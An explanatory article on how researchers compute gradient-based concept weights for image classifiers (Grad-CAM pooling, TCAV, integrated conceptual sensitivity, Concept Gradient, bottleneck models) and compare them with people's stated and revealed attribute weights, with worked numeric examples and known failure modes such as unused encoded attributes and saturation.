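# Comparing a Model's Attribute Weights with Human Attribute Weights in Classification

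## Attributes, decision weights and the two sides of the comparison

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as photographs into cats and horses or loan applicants into good and bad risks. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. People sort things too, and when asked why an animal is a horse, they usually name properties such as its long head or the build of its legs. An attribute is a property that people can name and that bears on which class an item belongs to. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained models reach their outputs, mostly call attributes "concepts". An attribute's decision weight is how much it counts in a person's or a model's decision.

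Researchers compare the two sets of weights to find out whether a model that gets the right answers reaches them in a similar way to people. Sometimes it apparently does not. Wang and Zhu (2022) report in *TCNL* that people ranked the head first for telling mammals apart, while a network, judging by its gradients, gave most weight to overall shape. But "weight" can refer to several quantities, which can rank the same two attributes differently in the same model.

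### Sensitivity, contribution and necessity

Take a program that decides whether a photograph shows a horse. Suppose that someone has already rated each photograph from 0 (absent) to 10 (unmistakable) on two attributes, a horse-like head and a horse-like outline. The program computes

horse score = 3 × head + 2 × outline

and gives the alternative, "not a horse", a fixed score of 20. The higher score wins. Numbers like these, which a classifier gives to the classes before it turns them into probabilities, are class scores, or logits. A real network works the same way at this last stage: it produces one score for each class, and the largest decides.

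In one photograph the horse has turned its head away, so the head gets a rating of 2 and the outline gets 8. The horse score is 6 + 16 = 22, and the program classifies the animal as a horse. How much did each attribute count?

One way to find out is to change one rating slightly and see how much the score changes. Raising the head rating from 2 to 2.1 raises the horse score from 22 to 22.3, which is three points of score per point of rating. The same change to the outline rating adds only two points per point. This rate of change is the attribute's sensitivity, and by this measure the head ranks first. The gradient is the list of these rates for all the attributes (in calculus, the partial derivatives of the class score). A linear model's formula gives the gradient directly because, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) notes, the model's coefficients are its partial derivatives.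 In a neural network, the rates generally change from item to item. An image network also takes in pixels rather than attribute ratings, so researchers must first find where the network represents an attribute.

An attribute's contribution is how much of the class score it accounts for, relative to a baseline in which the attribute is absent or average. Against a baseline of 0, the head contributes 6 points and the outline 16, so the outline ranks first. Changing the baseline can reverse this order, even with the same scorer and photograph. If the baseline is instead an average photograph with a 6 on both attributes, the head contributes 3 × (2 − 6) = −12 and the outline 2 × (8 − 6) = 4. The head now counts against "horse", and its contribution is the larger of the two in absolute value.

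An attribute is necessary if removing it changes the decision, regardless of how far the score falls. Removing the head lowers the horse score to 16, and removing the outline lowers it to 6. Both scores are below 20, so the decision changes in each case, and the two attributes are equally necessary.

| | Head | Outline |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in the photograph | 2 | 8 |
| Sensitivity (score per point of rating) | 3 | 2 |
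| Contribution (baseline of 0) | 6 | 16 |
| Horse score once the attribute is gone | 16 | 6 |
| Necessary for the answer "horse"? | yes | yes |

Whether an attribute is necessary also depends on how close the decision was. If "not a horse" had scored 10, only the outline would have been necessary, and if it had scored 5, neither attribute would have been. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal and Tan, 2020) uses an even smaller scorer, which outputs yes when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, where each x is 0 or 1. When all three are 1, the total is 0.6 and only x₁ is necessary. If x₃ is 0 instead, x₂ becomes necessary too, although it still contributes 0.1.

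The distinction between sensitivity and contribution is well established. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money put in and the other 10 times. An investor who puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second ends up with $115,000. The second has the higher sensitivity, so it is the better place for the next dollar, but the first contributed $105,000 of the total. With nonlinear functions, an input can have zero sensitivity and still contribute the entire output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) gives the example of sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) when both inputs are zero. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the output of 1 comes entirely from cos(X₂).

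*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that, even for linear models, no method can give one number per attribute that serves both purposes. Its reason is that a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, one slope per input and a constant, so a list of D numbers must leave something out.

The distinction matters because these quantities often disagree on real models. Mothilal and Tan took models trained on income and credit data, ranked the attributes with LIME and SHAP (two common methods that score each attribute's share in a prediction), and checked whether changing the top-ranked attributes would flip the decision. The top attributes were often neither necessary for the decision nor sufficient to secure it. On a model that predicts hospital admission from over 200 attributes, LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint first, SHAP ranked demographic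 attributes first, and DiCE, which searches for small changes that flip the answer, ranked triage information first. Differences in what the methods measure explain much of this disagreement, but not all of it, because LIME and SHAP are meant to measure much the same thing and still disagree.

Removing an attribute is less simple than it looks in the horse scorer, because something has to replace the head in a photograph of a horse. Researchers often cover the region with a grey patch, and Ancona and colleagues show that the size of the patch affects which parts of the image seem to matter. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) instead changes a named attribute and defines necessity as the probability that the answer flips when the attribute changes, among images that have the attribute and get a positive answer. Necessity then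 becomes a graded weight over many decisions instead of a yes-or-no property of one.

### One item or many

A local weight applies to a single item, and a global weight summarises many items or a whole class. In the horse scorer, the sensitivities are 3 and 2 for every photograph, so local and global sensitivity are the same. Contributions differ between photographs, so a global contribution requires a choice about how to combine them. For example, if an attribute adds 10 points in half the photographs and subtracts 10 in the other half, its average contribution is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 10.

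The gap can be even wider for necessity, because a class can have no globally necessary attribute even when individual decisions within it have clear locally necessary ones. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend. It picks the beach whenever the day is hot. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing, and otherwise the cinema. Heat is globally necessary for the beach, because the classifier never picks the beach without it. If the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, both attributes are locally necessary for the mountain, because changing either one changes the decision. But nothing is globally necessary for the mountain, because the classifier also picks it when the day is freezing and the friend likes skiing.

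In the technical papers, "local" and "global" have a second meaning. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the terms the same way but notes that other work uses them differently.

### Asking people and watching them choose

Researchers cannot compute a gradient through a person, but they can ask people how important each attribute was, which gives stated weights, or infer importance from a series of choices, which gives revealed weights.

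Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, collected both. In their first study people chose a high school 14 times, each time from three invented schools that differed on seven attributes such as graduation rate and average test score. Afterwards they reported what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. To get the revealed weights, Cash and Oppenheimer fitted a statistical model that gives every level of every attribute a utility U, a number for how much the person likes it, and then computed

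revealed weight of attribute j = 100 × (max Uⱼ − min Uⱼ) / Σᵢ (max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ).

An attribute thus weighs more the further it can move a person's liking between its worst and best level, as a share of what all the attributes can do together. (It follows that the weight depends on how wide a range of levels the researchers offered.)

Stated and revealed weights correlated at only 0.52 on average in that study, and at 0.34 to 0.54 across all four studies. Part of the shortfall is due to noise, since even simulated respondents who chose exactly in line with the weights they had been given reached only about 0.79. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found higher average correlations of 0.57 for choices between films and 0.80 to 0.86 for choices between rental homes. The figures are not directly comparable, because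 Morris and colleagues correlated the weights within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated them across people, one attribute at a time.

Because people's stated weights differ somewhat from their revealed weights, a model that matched their revealed weights perfectly would still differ somewhat from their stated weights.

Language models have stated weights too. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two language models to choose according to particular weights. The weights the models then reported correlated with the ones guiding their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that 61.0% of the time, the attribute a model named as decisive matched the one its choices revealed.

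### The steps of a comparison

A comparison of model weights with human weights runs through six steps, and each has its own way of failing.

1. Choose the task and the list of attributes. If the list omits something the model relies on, the remaining weights may look sensible and explain nothing, as in an example by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, where leaving out one attribute reduces prediction from all the others to guesswork.
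2. Compute the model's weights. The method may answer a question nobody asked: *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found plain gradients unsuitable for showing what an attribute did to an individual prediction, since they report only how responsive the model is.
3. Measure the human weights, stated or revealed. The researchers' picture of how people choose may be wrong for most of them, given that only 40% of the participants in the studies by Morris and colleagues weighed up all the attributes and added the results.
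4. Put both sets on one scale, commonly by dividing each weight by the total so that the shares sum to 1. Shares look comparable even when the quantities behind them are not, and in the horse photograph the head's share is 0.60 by sensitivity and 0.27 by contribution.
5. Measure agreement, with a correlation or some similar coefficient. A badly chosen coefficient comes out high whatever the data, which is why *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) keeps one such measure out of its main text: with every average between 1 and 6, almost any two profiles would have agreed.
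6. Interpret the result. A gap that came from the choice of method, scale or question can pass for a difference in how the two deciders reason.

### Same answers, different weights

Checking whether a model gives the same answers as people is much easier than comparing weights, but matching answers do not show that the weights match. If head and outline always get the same rating as each other in a test collection, the horse scorer, 3 × head + 2 × outline, produces the same score for each photograph as 5 × head or 5 × outline would. All three scorers then have identical accuracy, and the results cannot distinguish them. For the horse with its head turned away, they produce 22, 10 and 40, so the first and third classify it as a horse and the second does not.

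Statisticians call the many distinct models that perform about equally well on one task the Rashomon set, an idea *VAR* (2025) credits Leo Breiman with first discussing. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as all models whose expected error exceeds a reference model's by at most a small amount ε. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) measures how much each model in the set relies on each attribute, rather than examining only the one model that training produced. Similarly, a person and a network with the same accuracy may weigh the attributes alike, or one may rely on the head and the other on the outline, so accuracy alone cannot show whether their weights match.

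Two recent results suggest that this worry matters in practice. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast a small chaotic system with known equations, from which they could independently calculate the correct sensitivities and contributions. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, yet its sensitivities and contributions could be furthest from the correct ones where it forecast best. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents built on three AI models from 2025. On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones. For those 13, a program given only the scores could barely tell people from agents (an average AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing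 and 1 is perfect), while one given data on how they did the task, such as whether they stuck with a choice after a win, reached 0.88. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which has an obvious interest in the finding, and such habits are not attribute weights. Still, the result shows that people and agents can get similar scores in different ways.

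## How a concept weight is computed from gradients

Unlike the horse scorer's gradient, which lists attribute weights, an image network's gradient with respect to its input lists only pixel weights. To get a weight for "head", researchers have to find something inside the network that represents the head and then measure how the class score changes with it.

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the class scores. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, works backwards from a class score to compute how fast that score changes with each activation. These rates of change are the gradients, and they take little computation to get at any layer. The methods differ mainly in what they treat as the attribute, which can be a block of the network, a direction in one of its layers, the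 output of a second network, or a number that the network must compute before it computes the class scores.

### A block for each attribute

The simplest case is a network built with a separate part for each attribute. In Wang and Zhu's mammal network, shared early layers feed four blocks, one each for head, torso, leg and shape, and the classifier receives all four outputs. During training, another network must redraw an annotated picture of each attribute from its block's output, which pushes the block to encode that attribute. To compute an attribute's weight, Wang and Zhu backpropagated the class score to its block.

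A block has many activations, each with its own gradient, so these have to be pooled into one number. Wang and Zhu cite Grad-CAM for this, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, devised to show which region of an image supports a class. The image networks it was made for produce stacks of grids, called channels, in which each channel responds to some pattern at each position in the image. Grad-CAM gives channel k the weight

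αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j),

where y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's activation at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions. If a channel has only four positions, with gradients of 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2, its weight is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2.

This weight is a sensitivity. Grad-CAM also multiplies each channel's activations by the channel's weight, adds up the results and sets any negative sums to zero. Its heat map therefore depends on both the gradients and how active the channels are, which makes it closer to a contribution. A concept weight that uses only the gradients omits these steps.

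Grad-CAM computes one weight per channel, and a block usually has many channels, so getting one weight per attribute requires more pooling. Wang and Zhu do not say how they pooled the weights or whether they kept their signs. Their four attribute weights add up to 1, so they must have rescaled them at some point.

### A direction for each attribute

Most networks have no separate blocks for attributes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for such networks called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which needs no retraining. It treats an attribute as a direction in the space of a layer's activations:

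1. Collect pictures that show the attribute, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one chosen layer for each picture, as one long list of numbers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of lists. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the side with the attribute.
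4. For each image x in the class of interest, such as zebras, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a) · v. Here a is the image's list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the class score. S(x) is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the attribute's direction.
5. Report the TCAV score, which is the number of class images with S(x) > 0 divided by the number of class images.

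With a layer of two activations, a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the directional derivative is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. It is positive, so this image counts towards the TCAV score.

The TCAV score is the fraction of photographs with a positive derivative, so a derivative of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 50. Suppose stripes have a derivative of 0.01 in 95 out of 100 zebra photographs and a slightly negative one in the rest, while a savannah background has a derivative of 5 in 60 photographs and 0 in the others. Stripes get a TCAV score of 0.95 and the background gets 0.60, although the zebra score responds far more strongly to the background. Kim and colleagues point out that their score depends only on the sign and that a different measure could take size into account. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds* that TCAV avoids sizes because directional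 derivatives have no known scale, so there is no obvious way to tell a large one from a small one.

A TCAV score of 0 means that moving towards the attribute never raises the class score, not that the attribute is irrelevant. The neutral value is around 0.5, because a meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it. Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times (typically 500), each time against a different batch of random pictures, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. According to Schrouff and colleagues, the published code instead compares the scores with those of random CAVs. An attribute with a tiny but consistent influence can pass either test.

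Another difficulty is that the CAVs for overlapping attributes, such as brown hair and black hair, point in similar directions, since both are partly directions for hair. In such cases, Kim and colleagues fit a relative CAV, which separates pictures of one attribute from pictures of similar attributes instead of from random pictures. For example, a relative CAV for stripes separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. The resulting weight is for stripes relative to dots and mesh, and it can change if the comparison attributes change.

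Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained several networks on pictures of things like cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed at the bottom. They varied how reliable the captions were, so that some networks came to depend on the object and others on the caption. They then checked which cue each network used by showing it only the object or only the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Yeh and colleagues summarise a study of 50 people in which participants who saw heat maps of important pixels identified the cue a network depended on only 52% of the time, while those who saw TCAV scores almost always identified it. These results are good evidence that TCAV can distinguish a cue that a network uses from one that it ignores. The caption test does not show whether TCAV can rank four attributes that a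 network uses to different degrees, which is harder.

### Adding up gradients along a path

A directional derivative measures only how the model's output changes near the current image. Schrouff and colleagues note that a high value could accompany a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. They also found that TCAV can mark an attribute as significant when the network does not use it.

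Their alternative builds on integrated gradients, a method that computes contributions instead of sensitivities. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way. The contribution of input i is

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the path from x′ to x),

where x′ is the baseline and F is the network's output. Suppose that a horse score rises by 3 points per point of head rating up to a rating of 5 and then levels off. At a rating of 8 the gradient is 0, so the head appears not to matter. On the path from 0 to 8 the average gradient is 15/8, and multiplying by the distance of 8 gives a contribution of 15 points, which is correct.

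Schrouff and colleagues apply the same idea along a CAV, in a method they call Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS):

ICS = ((a − a′) · v) × (average of ∇h · v on the path from a′ to a).

The first factor is how far the image lies from the baseline in the attribute's direction, and the second is the model's average sensitivity to the attribute along the path from the baseline to the image. Averaging ICS over the images of a class gives a global weight that, unlike the TCAV score, depends on the size of each image's value.

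The result depends on the baseline, as any contribution does. Besides black and white images, Schrouff and colleagues tried attribute-specific baselines, which take the image's own activations and move them a distance λ against the CAV, so that a′ = a − λv. The formula then reduces to h(a) − h(a′), which is how much the output falls when some of the attribute is removed. One version picks the λ that puts a′ exactly on the step 3 classifier's boundary between attribute present and attribute absent. Unlike ordinary integrated gradients, ICS values for a list of attributes need not add up to the total change in the output, so they are not shares of that change.

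### Dividing one gradient by another

A CAV can represent an attribute only if a straight boundary in some layer separates the pictures that have the attribute from those that do not. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) dropped this requirement by training a second network, g, to predict the attribute from the same input as the classifier, f. *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) is a revised version published after peer review.

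The derivation is easiest to follow when the input x is a single number. The aim is to find dy/dc, the change in the class score y per unit of the attribute c. Neither network computes it directly, but both depend on x, so the chain rule gives

dy/dc = dy/dx × dx/dc = f′(x) / g′(x).

If a small step in x raises the class score at a rate of 6 and the attribute at a rate of 2, the class score rises by 3 points for each unit the attribute rises.

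An image consists of many numbers, and there are countless ways to change them that raise the attribute by one unit. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a colour value and a shape value and computes the score colour − shape, with colour as the attribute. Raising colour by 1 while keeping shape fixed raises the score by 1. Raising colour by 1 and shape by α changes the score by 1 − α. Both raise the attribute equally, but the second mixes in an effect of shape. Bai and colleagues prove that every way of going from the attribute back to the input consists of one fixed part plus a part that leaves the attribute unchanged, such as the change in shape here. They set the second part to zero, which gives the smallest change to the input that raises the attribute by the required amount.

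The fixed part is the pseudo-inverse of g's gradient, written with a dagger, which takes the place of an inverse where no ordinary inverse exists. The general formula is

CG(x) = ∇g(x)† ∇f(x),

and for a single attribute it becomes

CG(x) = (∇g(x) · ∇f(x)) / ‖∇g(x)‖²,

the inner product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the attribute's gradient. The inputs are an image, the classifier and the attribute network, and the output is a signed number of points of class score per unit of the attribute. As with TCAV, researchers can also compute it at an inner layer, with that layer's activations in the place of x.

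If g is linear, Concept Gradient equals the directional derivative from TCAV divided by the length of the vector v before it was rescaled to 1. The two always have the same sign, so the TCAV score is the same, but their sizes can differ. Bai and colleagues construct a network that computes y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, with attributes c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₁, so c₁ should get ten times the weight of c₀. However, a hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size. At that layer, the directional derivatives are 10 for c₀ and 1 for c₁, which is the wrong order, whereas Concept Gradient gives the correct 0.1 and 1. They found little sign of this problem in trained networks, where different ways of rescaling the gradients gave almost the same results.

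In the 2022 version, Bai and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They trained a small network on y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, where each attribute is the sine of a multiple of one input, so the correct weights are the two coefficients. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs, depending on the layer. CAVs handle curved attributes such as sines badly, so this test confirms the mathematics more than it predicts how large the advantage will be on photographs.

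### One attribute at a time, or all together

The general formula can take a whole list of attributes at once, and the answers can then be very different. Bai and colleagues give the example of

y = x₀ + x₁, with c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁.

The gradient of y is (1, 1). The gradient of c₀ is (1, 0), so on its own c₀ gets a weight of 1/1 = 1. The gradient of c₁ is (1, 0.1), so on its own c₁ gets 1.1/1.01, or about 1.09. (The paper prints 1.01, apparently by mistake.)

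Together, the weights must satisfy y = w₀c₀ + w₁c₁ for all inputs. Since x₁ enters only through c₁, with a coefficient of 0.1, w₁ must be 10. The coefficient of x₀ is then w₀ + 10, which must equal 1, so w₀ is −9. For example, if x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 3, then y = 5, c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 2.3, and the weights give −9 × 2 + 10 × 2.3 = 5.

So c₀ has a weight of either 1 or −9, and neither is simply wrong, because they measure different things. The weight of 1 is the change in y when c₀ rises by one unit through the smallest possible change to the input, which is to raise x₀ by 1. This also raises c₁ by 1. The weight of −9 is the change in y when c₀ rises by one unit and c₁ is held fixed. To keep c₁ fixed while x₀ rises by 1, x₁ has to fall by 10, so y changes by 1 − 10 = −9. The same distinction exists in regression between the slope of an outcome on one variable alone and its slope with the other variables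 held constant.

One-at-a-time weights count the overlap between attributes twice. Raising x₀ by 1 raises both attributes by 1, so the separate weights would predict a rise in y of 2.09, but the actual rise is 1. The joint weights give the correct rise (−9 + 10 = 1), but they become extreme when two attributes are nearly the same. If c₁ were x₀ + 0.01x₁, the joint weights would be −99 and 100, while the separate ones would barely change. This matters for attributes like "head" and "shape", because an animal's outline includes the outline of its head. A large negative joint weight for the head could mean only that the head counts against the class when the whole outline is held fixed, which is probably not what people mean when they rate the head's importance.

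### Testing the weights on birds

Bai and colleagues ran their main test on about 11,000 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Annotators had marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and Bai and colleagues kept the 112 that were not too rare. They trained networks to name the species, then computed a weight for each attribute in each photograph. Their measure, recall at 30, is the share of a photograph's marked attributes that are among the 30 with the highest weights. For whole species, they decided which attributes each species has by a majority vote over its photographs' labels, and ranked the attributes by how often the weight was positive, as TCAV does.

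| Network | CAV, per photograph | Concept Gradient, per photograph | TCAV, per species | Concept Gradient, per species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG-16 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

Picking 30 of the 112 attributes at random would find about 27% of the marked ones, so all of these results are well above chance. Concept Gradient scores highest in every row. Computing the weights for all attributes jointly did much worse. On Inception v3, it reduced recall per photograph from 0.612 to 0.345, which is not far above chance.

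The labels record only which attributes are present, although Bai and colleagues describe them as the true importance of the attributes. An annotator who marks a bird as having a hooked bill and a white breast has not said which matters more for identifying the species, or which the network uses. A method could therefore score perfectly by ranking every present attribute above every absent one, even if the decisive attribute came thirtieth. If a network recognised a species by its bill alone, accurate weights would rank the bill first and be about zero for everything else. Recall would then be poor, because the other marked attributes would be scattered at random through the ranking. The test therefore shows that the weights tend to fall on attributes the bird has, which is a reasonable check for gross errors but little evidence that the order is right. The finding that one-at-a-time weights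 agree better with the human labels than joint weights do is also little evidence about the order.

The choice of attribute network, g, also affects the results. In a separate comparison on the same birds, with gradients taken at the input layer, Bai and colleagues explained an Inception v3 classifier using attribute networks of different designs. Recall at 30 was 0.87 when the attribute network was also an Inception v3, but 0.54 with a ResNet-50 and 0.49 with a VGG-16. Their explanation is that two networks can recognise the same attribute from different information in the image, in which case their gradients point in different directions. They therefore start g as a copy of the classifier and retrain only as many of its last layers as it needs to predict the attributes well.

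Another of their tests comes closer to measuring importance. They trained a network on the records of 1,700 heart-attack patients to predict who would die, used the patients' complications as the attributes, and compared the weights with the medical literature. A second heart attack got the highest weight of the complications they list (3.47) and chest pain after the attack the lowest (−1.40), which fits what doctors report. Concept Gradient gave chronic heart failure a weight of 3.27, while the CAV version gave it −1.26, although the severe form kills about 40% of patients a year. But the literature describes what is dangerous for patients, so an accurate weight would disagree with it if the network had learned something false about heart failure.

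### Reading the weights off the last layer

With a concept bottleneck model, much of this work is unnecessary. Such a model first predicts the attributes from the image and then decides the class from those predictions alone. If the second step is linear, the score of class k is

scoreₖ = wₖ₁c₁ + wₖ₂c₂ + … + bₖ,

where each c is a predicted attribute and bₖ is a constant. As in any linear model, the coefficients are the gradient, so the concept weights are simply the wₖⱼ, one for each attribute j and class k. The horse scorer works like the second half of a bottleneck model, with weights of 3 and 2. If the second step is itself a nonlinear network, the gradient varies between images and has to be backpropagated as before, though there is nothing to pool, because each attribute is a single number.

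Selvaraju and colleagues show that pooling gradients, as Grad-CAM does, also gives the weights of the last layer, up to a constant shared by all channels, when the network averages each channel over the image and feeds the averages directly into a linear last layer. However, channels in an ordinary network are not trained to represent a named concept such as a head, whereas a bottleneck model learns from labels to produce a number for "head". That number may still carry other information, in which case its weight applies to that information as well.

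There is also a way to get similar weights from an ordinary network after training. Yeh and colleagues describe a method that takes the last layer's weights for a class and approximates them as a sum of CAVs, each multiplied by a coefficient:

wₖ ≈ αₖ₁v₁ + αₖ₂v₂ + … + αₖₘvₘ.

The coefficients are the concept weights. The method allows only a few nonzero coefficients, and it allows no negative ones because negative weights are harder to interpret. The weights therefore cannot show that an attribute counts against the class.

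### From gradients to a ranking

These methods produce different kinds of numbers.

| Method | Output | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradient | one signed number per attribute and image | class score per unit of activation |
| TCAV | one number from 0 to 1 per attribute and class | none (a share of images) |
| ICS | one signed number per attribute and image | change in the model's output |
| Concept Gradient | one signed number per attribute and image | class score per unit of predicted attribute |
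| Linear bottleneck | one signed number per attribute and class | class score per unit of predicted attribute |

Turning them into a ranking that can stand beside a human one takes several more choices, and each of them can change the order.

A signed weight shows whether an attribute counts for or against the class. An absolute value shows how much the attribute matters either way, which is probably closer to what people mean by importance. The result also depends on whether the signs are dropped before or after averaging. The four gradients in the Grad-CAM example (0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.2) average 0.2, but their absolute values average 0.3.

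**Sum or mean over a block.** Suppose the head block has 100 activations with a gradient of 0.02 each, and the shape block has 10 with a gradient of 0.1 each. The head ranks first by sum (2 against 1), but shape ranks first by mean (0.1 against 0.02). The sum is the effect of raising every activation in the block by one unit, so it favours large blocks.

**Scaling by spread.** A gradient is a rate per unit, but some attributes vary by many units from one image to the next and others hardly vary at all. Take

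score = 2 × head + 1 × shape,

and suppose that across the test images head has a standard deviation of 0.1 and shape has one of 1. The raw gradients are 2 and 1, so the head ranks first, with two thirds of the total. Multiplying each gradient by the attribute's spread gives 0.2 and 1, so shape ranks first, with about 83%. In these images, ordinary differences in shape move the score five times as much as ordinary differences in the head.

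Scaling is hard to avoid with pooled gradients, because activations have no natural unit. In the network that stored x₀ at a hundredth of its size, the raw gradient at the hidden layer was a hundred times too large, and multiplying by the spread would have cancelled the error exactly. But scaled weights depend on the image collection as well as the model. If every animal in the collection showed its head equally clearly, the head's weight would shrink towards zero, even though the model was the same. Cash and Oppenheimer's revealed weights also depend on the range of levels offered, so comparing them with unscaled gradients could produce a mismatch even if the person and the model used the same rule.

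The ranking of concepts can depend on how their weights are combined across images. Suppose shape has a weight of 1 in every image, while the head has a weight of 6 in half of them and −5 in the other half. Shape ranks first by the mean weight (1 against 0.5) and by the share of positive weights (also 1 against 0.5), but the head ranks first by the mean absolute weight (5.5 against 1). Bai and colleagues used the share of positive weights for the birds and the mean weight for the heart patients.

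These methods usually take the gradient of one class's score. But if a longer head raises the scores for "horse" and "cow" equally, head length gets a positive weight for "horse" even though it doesn't affect the choice between the two. The gradient of the difference between the two scores would be zero, which is the better weight to use if people were asked how they tell horses from cows.

Dividing each weight by the total makes the weights sum to 1. This preserves their order if they are all positive, but it discards their overall size and makes each share depend on which other attributes are on the list. Negative weights usually have to be made positive first, which can hide that an attribute counts against the class. In the example with c₀ and c₁, the one-at-a-time weights of 1 and 1.09 become shares of 0.48 and 0.52. The joint weights of −9 and 10 become almost the same shares, 0.47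 and 0.53, even though c₀ now counts heavily against the class.

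## Where gradient-based weights misstate what a model uses

Concept weights are no better than the gradients they are computed from, however carefully researchers pool and scale them. A weight can be high for an attribute that the network doesn't use, or close to zero for one that determines the output. It can also reflect a different attribute from the one it is labeled with. The main way to catch such errors is to change the attribute in the image and see whether the output changes, although this method has its own difficulties.

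### Encoded but unused

Networks can carry information that has no effect on their decisions. Schrouff and colleagues showed this with noisy black pictures of bars that were red or green and horizontal or vertical. They trained a small network to tell horizontal from vertical, with colour unrelated to orientation, and it got every test picture right. Changing the colour of the bars moved the network's output by an average of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, so colour had practically no effect on the answer.

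Even so, TCAV found colour significant in two of the network's three layers. A linear classifier could separate red from green perfectly in every layer, which is all that a CAV requires. Fitting a CAV ignores what later layers do with the information, so the CAV is rarely at an exact right angle to the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for every picture and the colour CAV is (0.01, 1). The directional derivative is then about 0.01 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1. If a slightly different set of pictures turned the CAV to (−0.01, 1), the score would be 0. Similarly, when Schrouff and colleagues refitted the CAVs on resampled pictures, the scores of irrelevant attributes jumped between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5. ICS, which takes size into account, stayed close to 0 for colour and was about 50% in one direction or the other for orientation.

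Networks do not always encode the attributes they leave unused. A second network, which sorted the same bars by colour, hardly encoded orientation, with an AUC of 0.59 in its first layer and 0.51 in its last.

The same weakness affects rankings on ordinary photographs. For the class "basketball", TCAV scored the ball, hoop, floor and jersey 1 each, the players' gender 0.85 and their skin tone 0.91. The four-way tie at the top is of little use for comparing rankings. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for gender and skin tone were no different from those of CAVs fitted to shuffled labels. Nobody knows which attributes this network actually uses, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that their result does not prove the network unbiased.

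### Saturation

Saturation causes the opposite error, in which an attribute decides the answer but gets a weight near zero. It happens where an output levels off. Classifiers turn class scores into probabilities with a function that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. For the horse scorer, 3 × head + 2 × outline against a fixed 20 for "not a horse", the probability of "horse" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = horse score − 20.

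This curve is called a sigmoid, and its slope is p × (1 − p). A photograph with a head rating of 6 and an outline rating of 4 has a horse score of 26, so z is 6 and p is 0.9975. The slope there is about 0.0025, so the head's gradient is 3 × 0.0025, or about 0.007. By this measure, one more point of head rating raises the probability by less than one percentage point. But removing the head lowers the horse score to 8 and the probability to about 0.00001, so the whole decision depends on the head.

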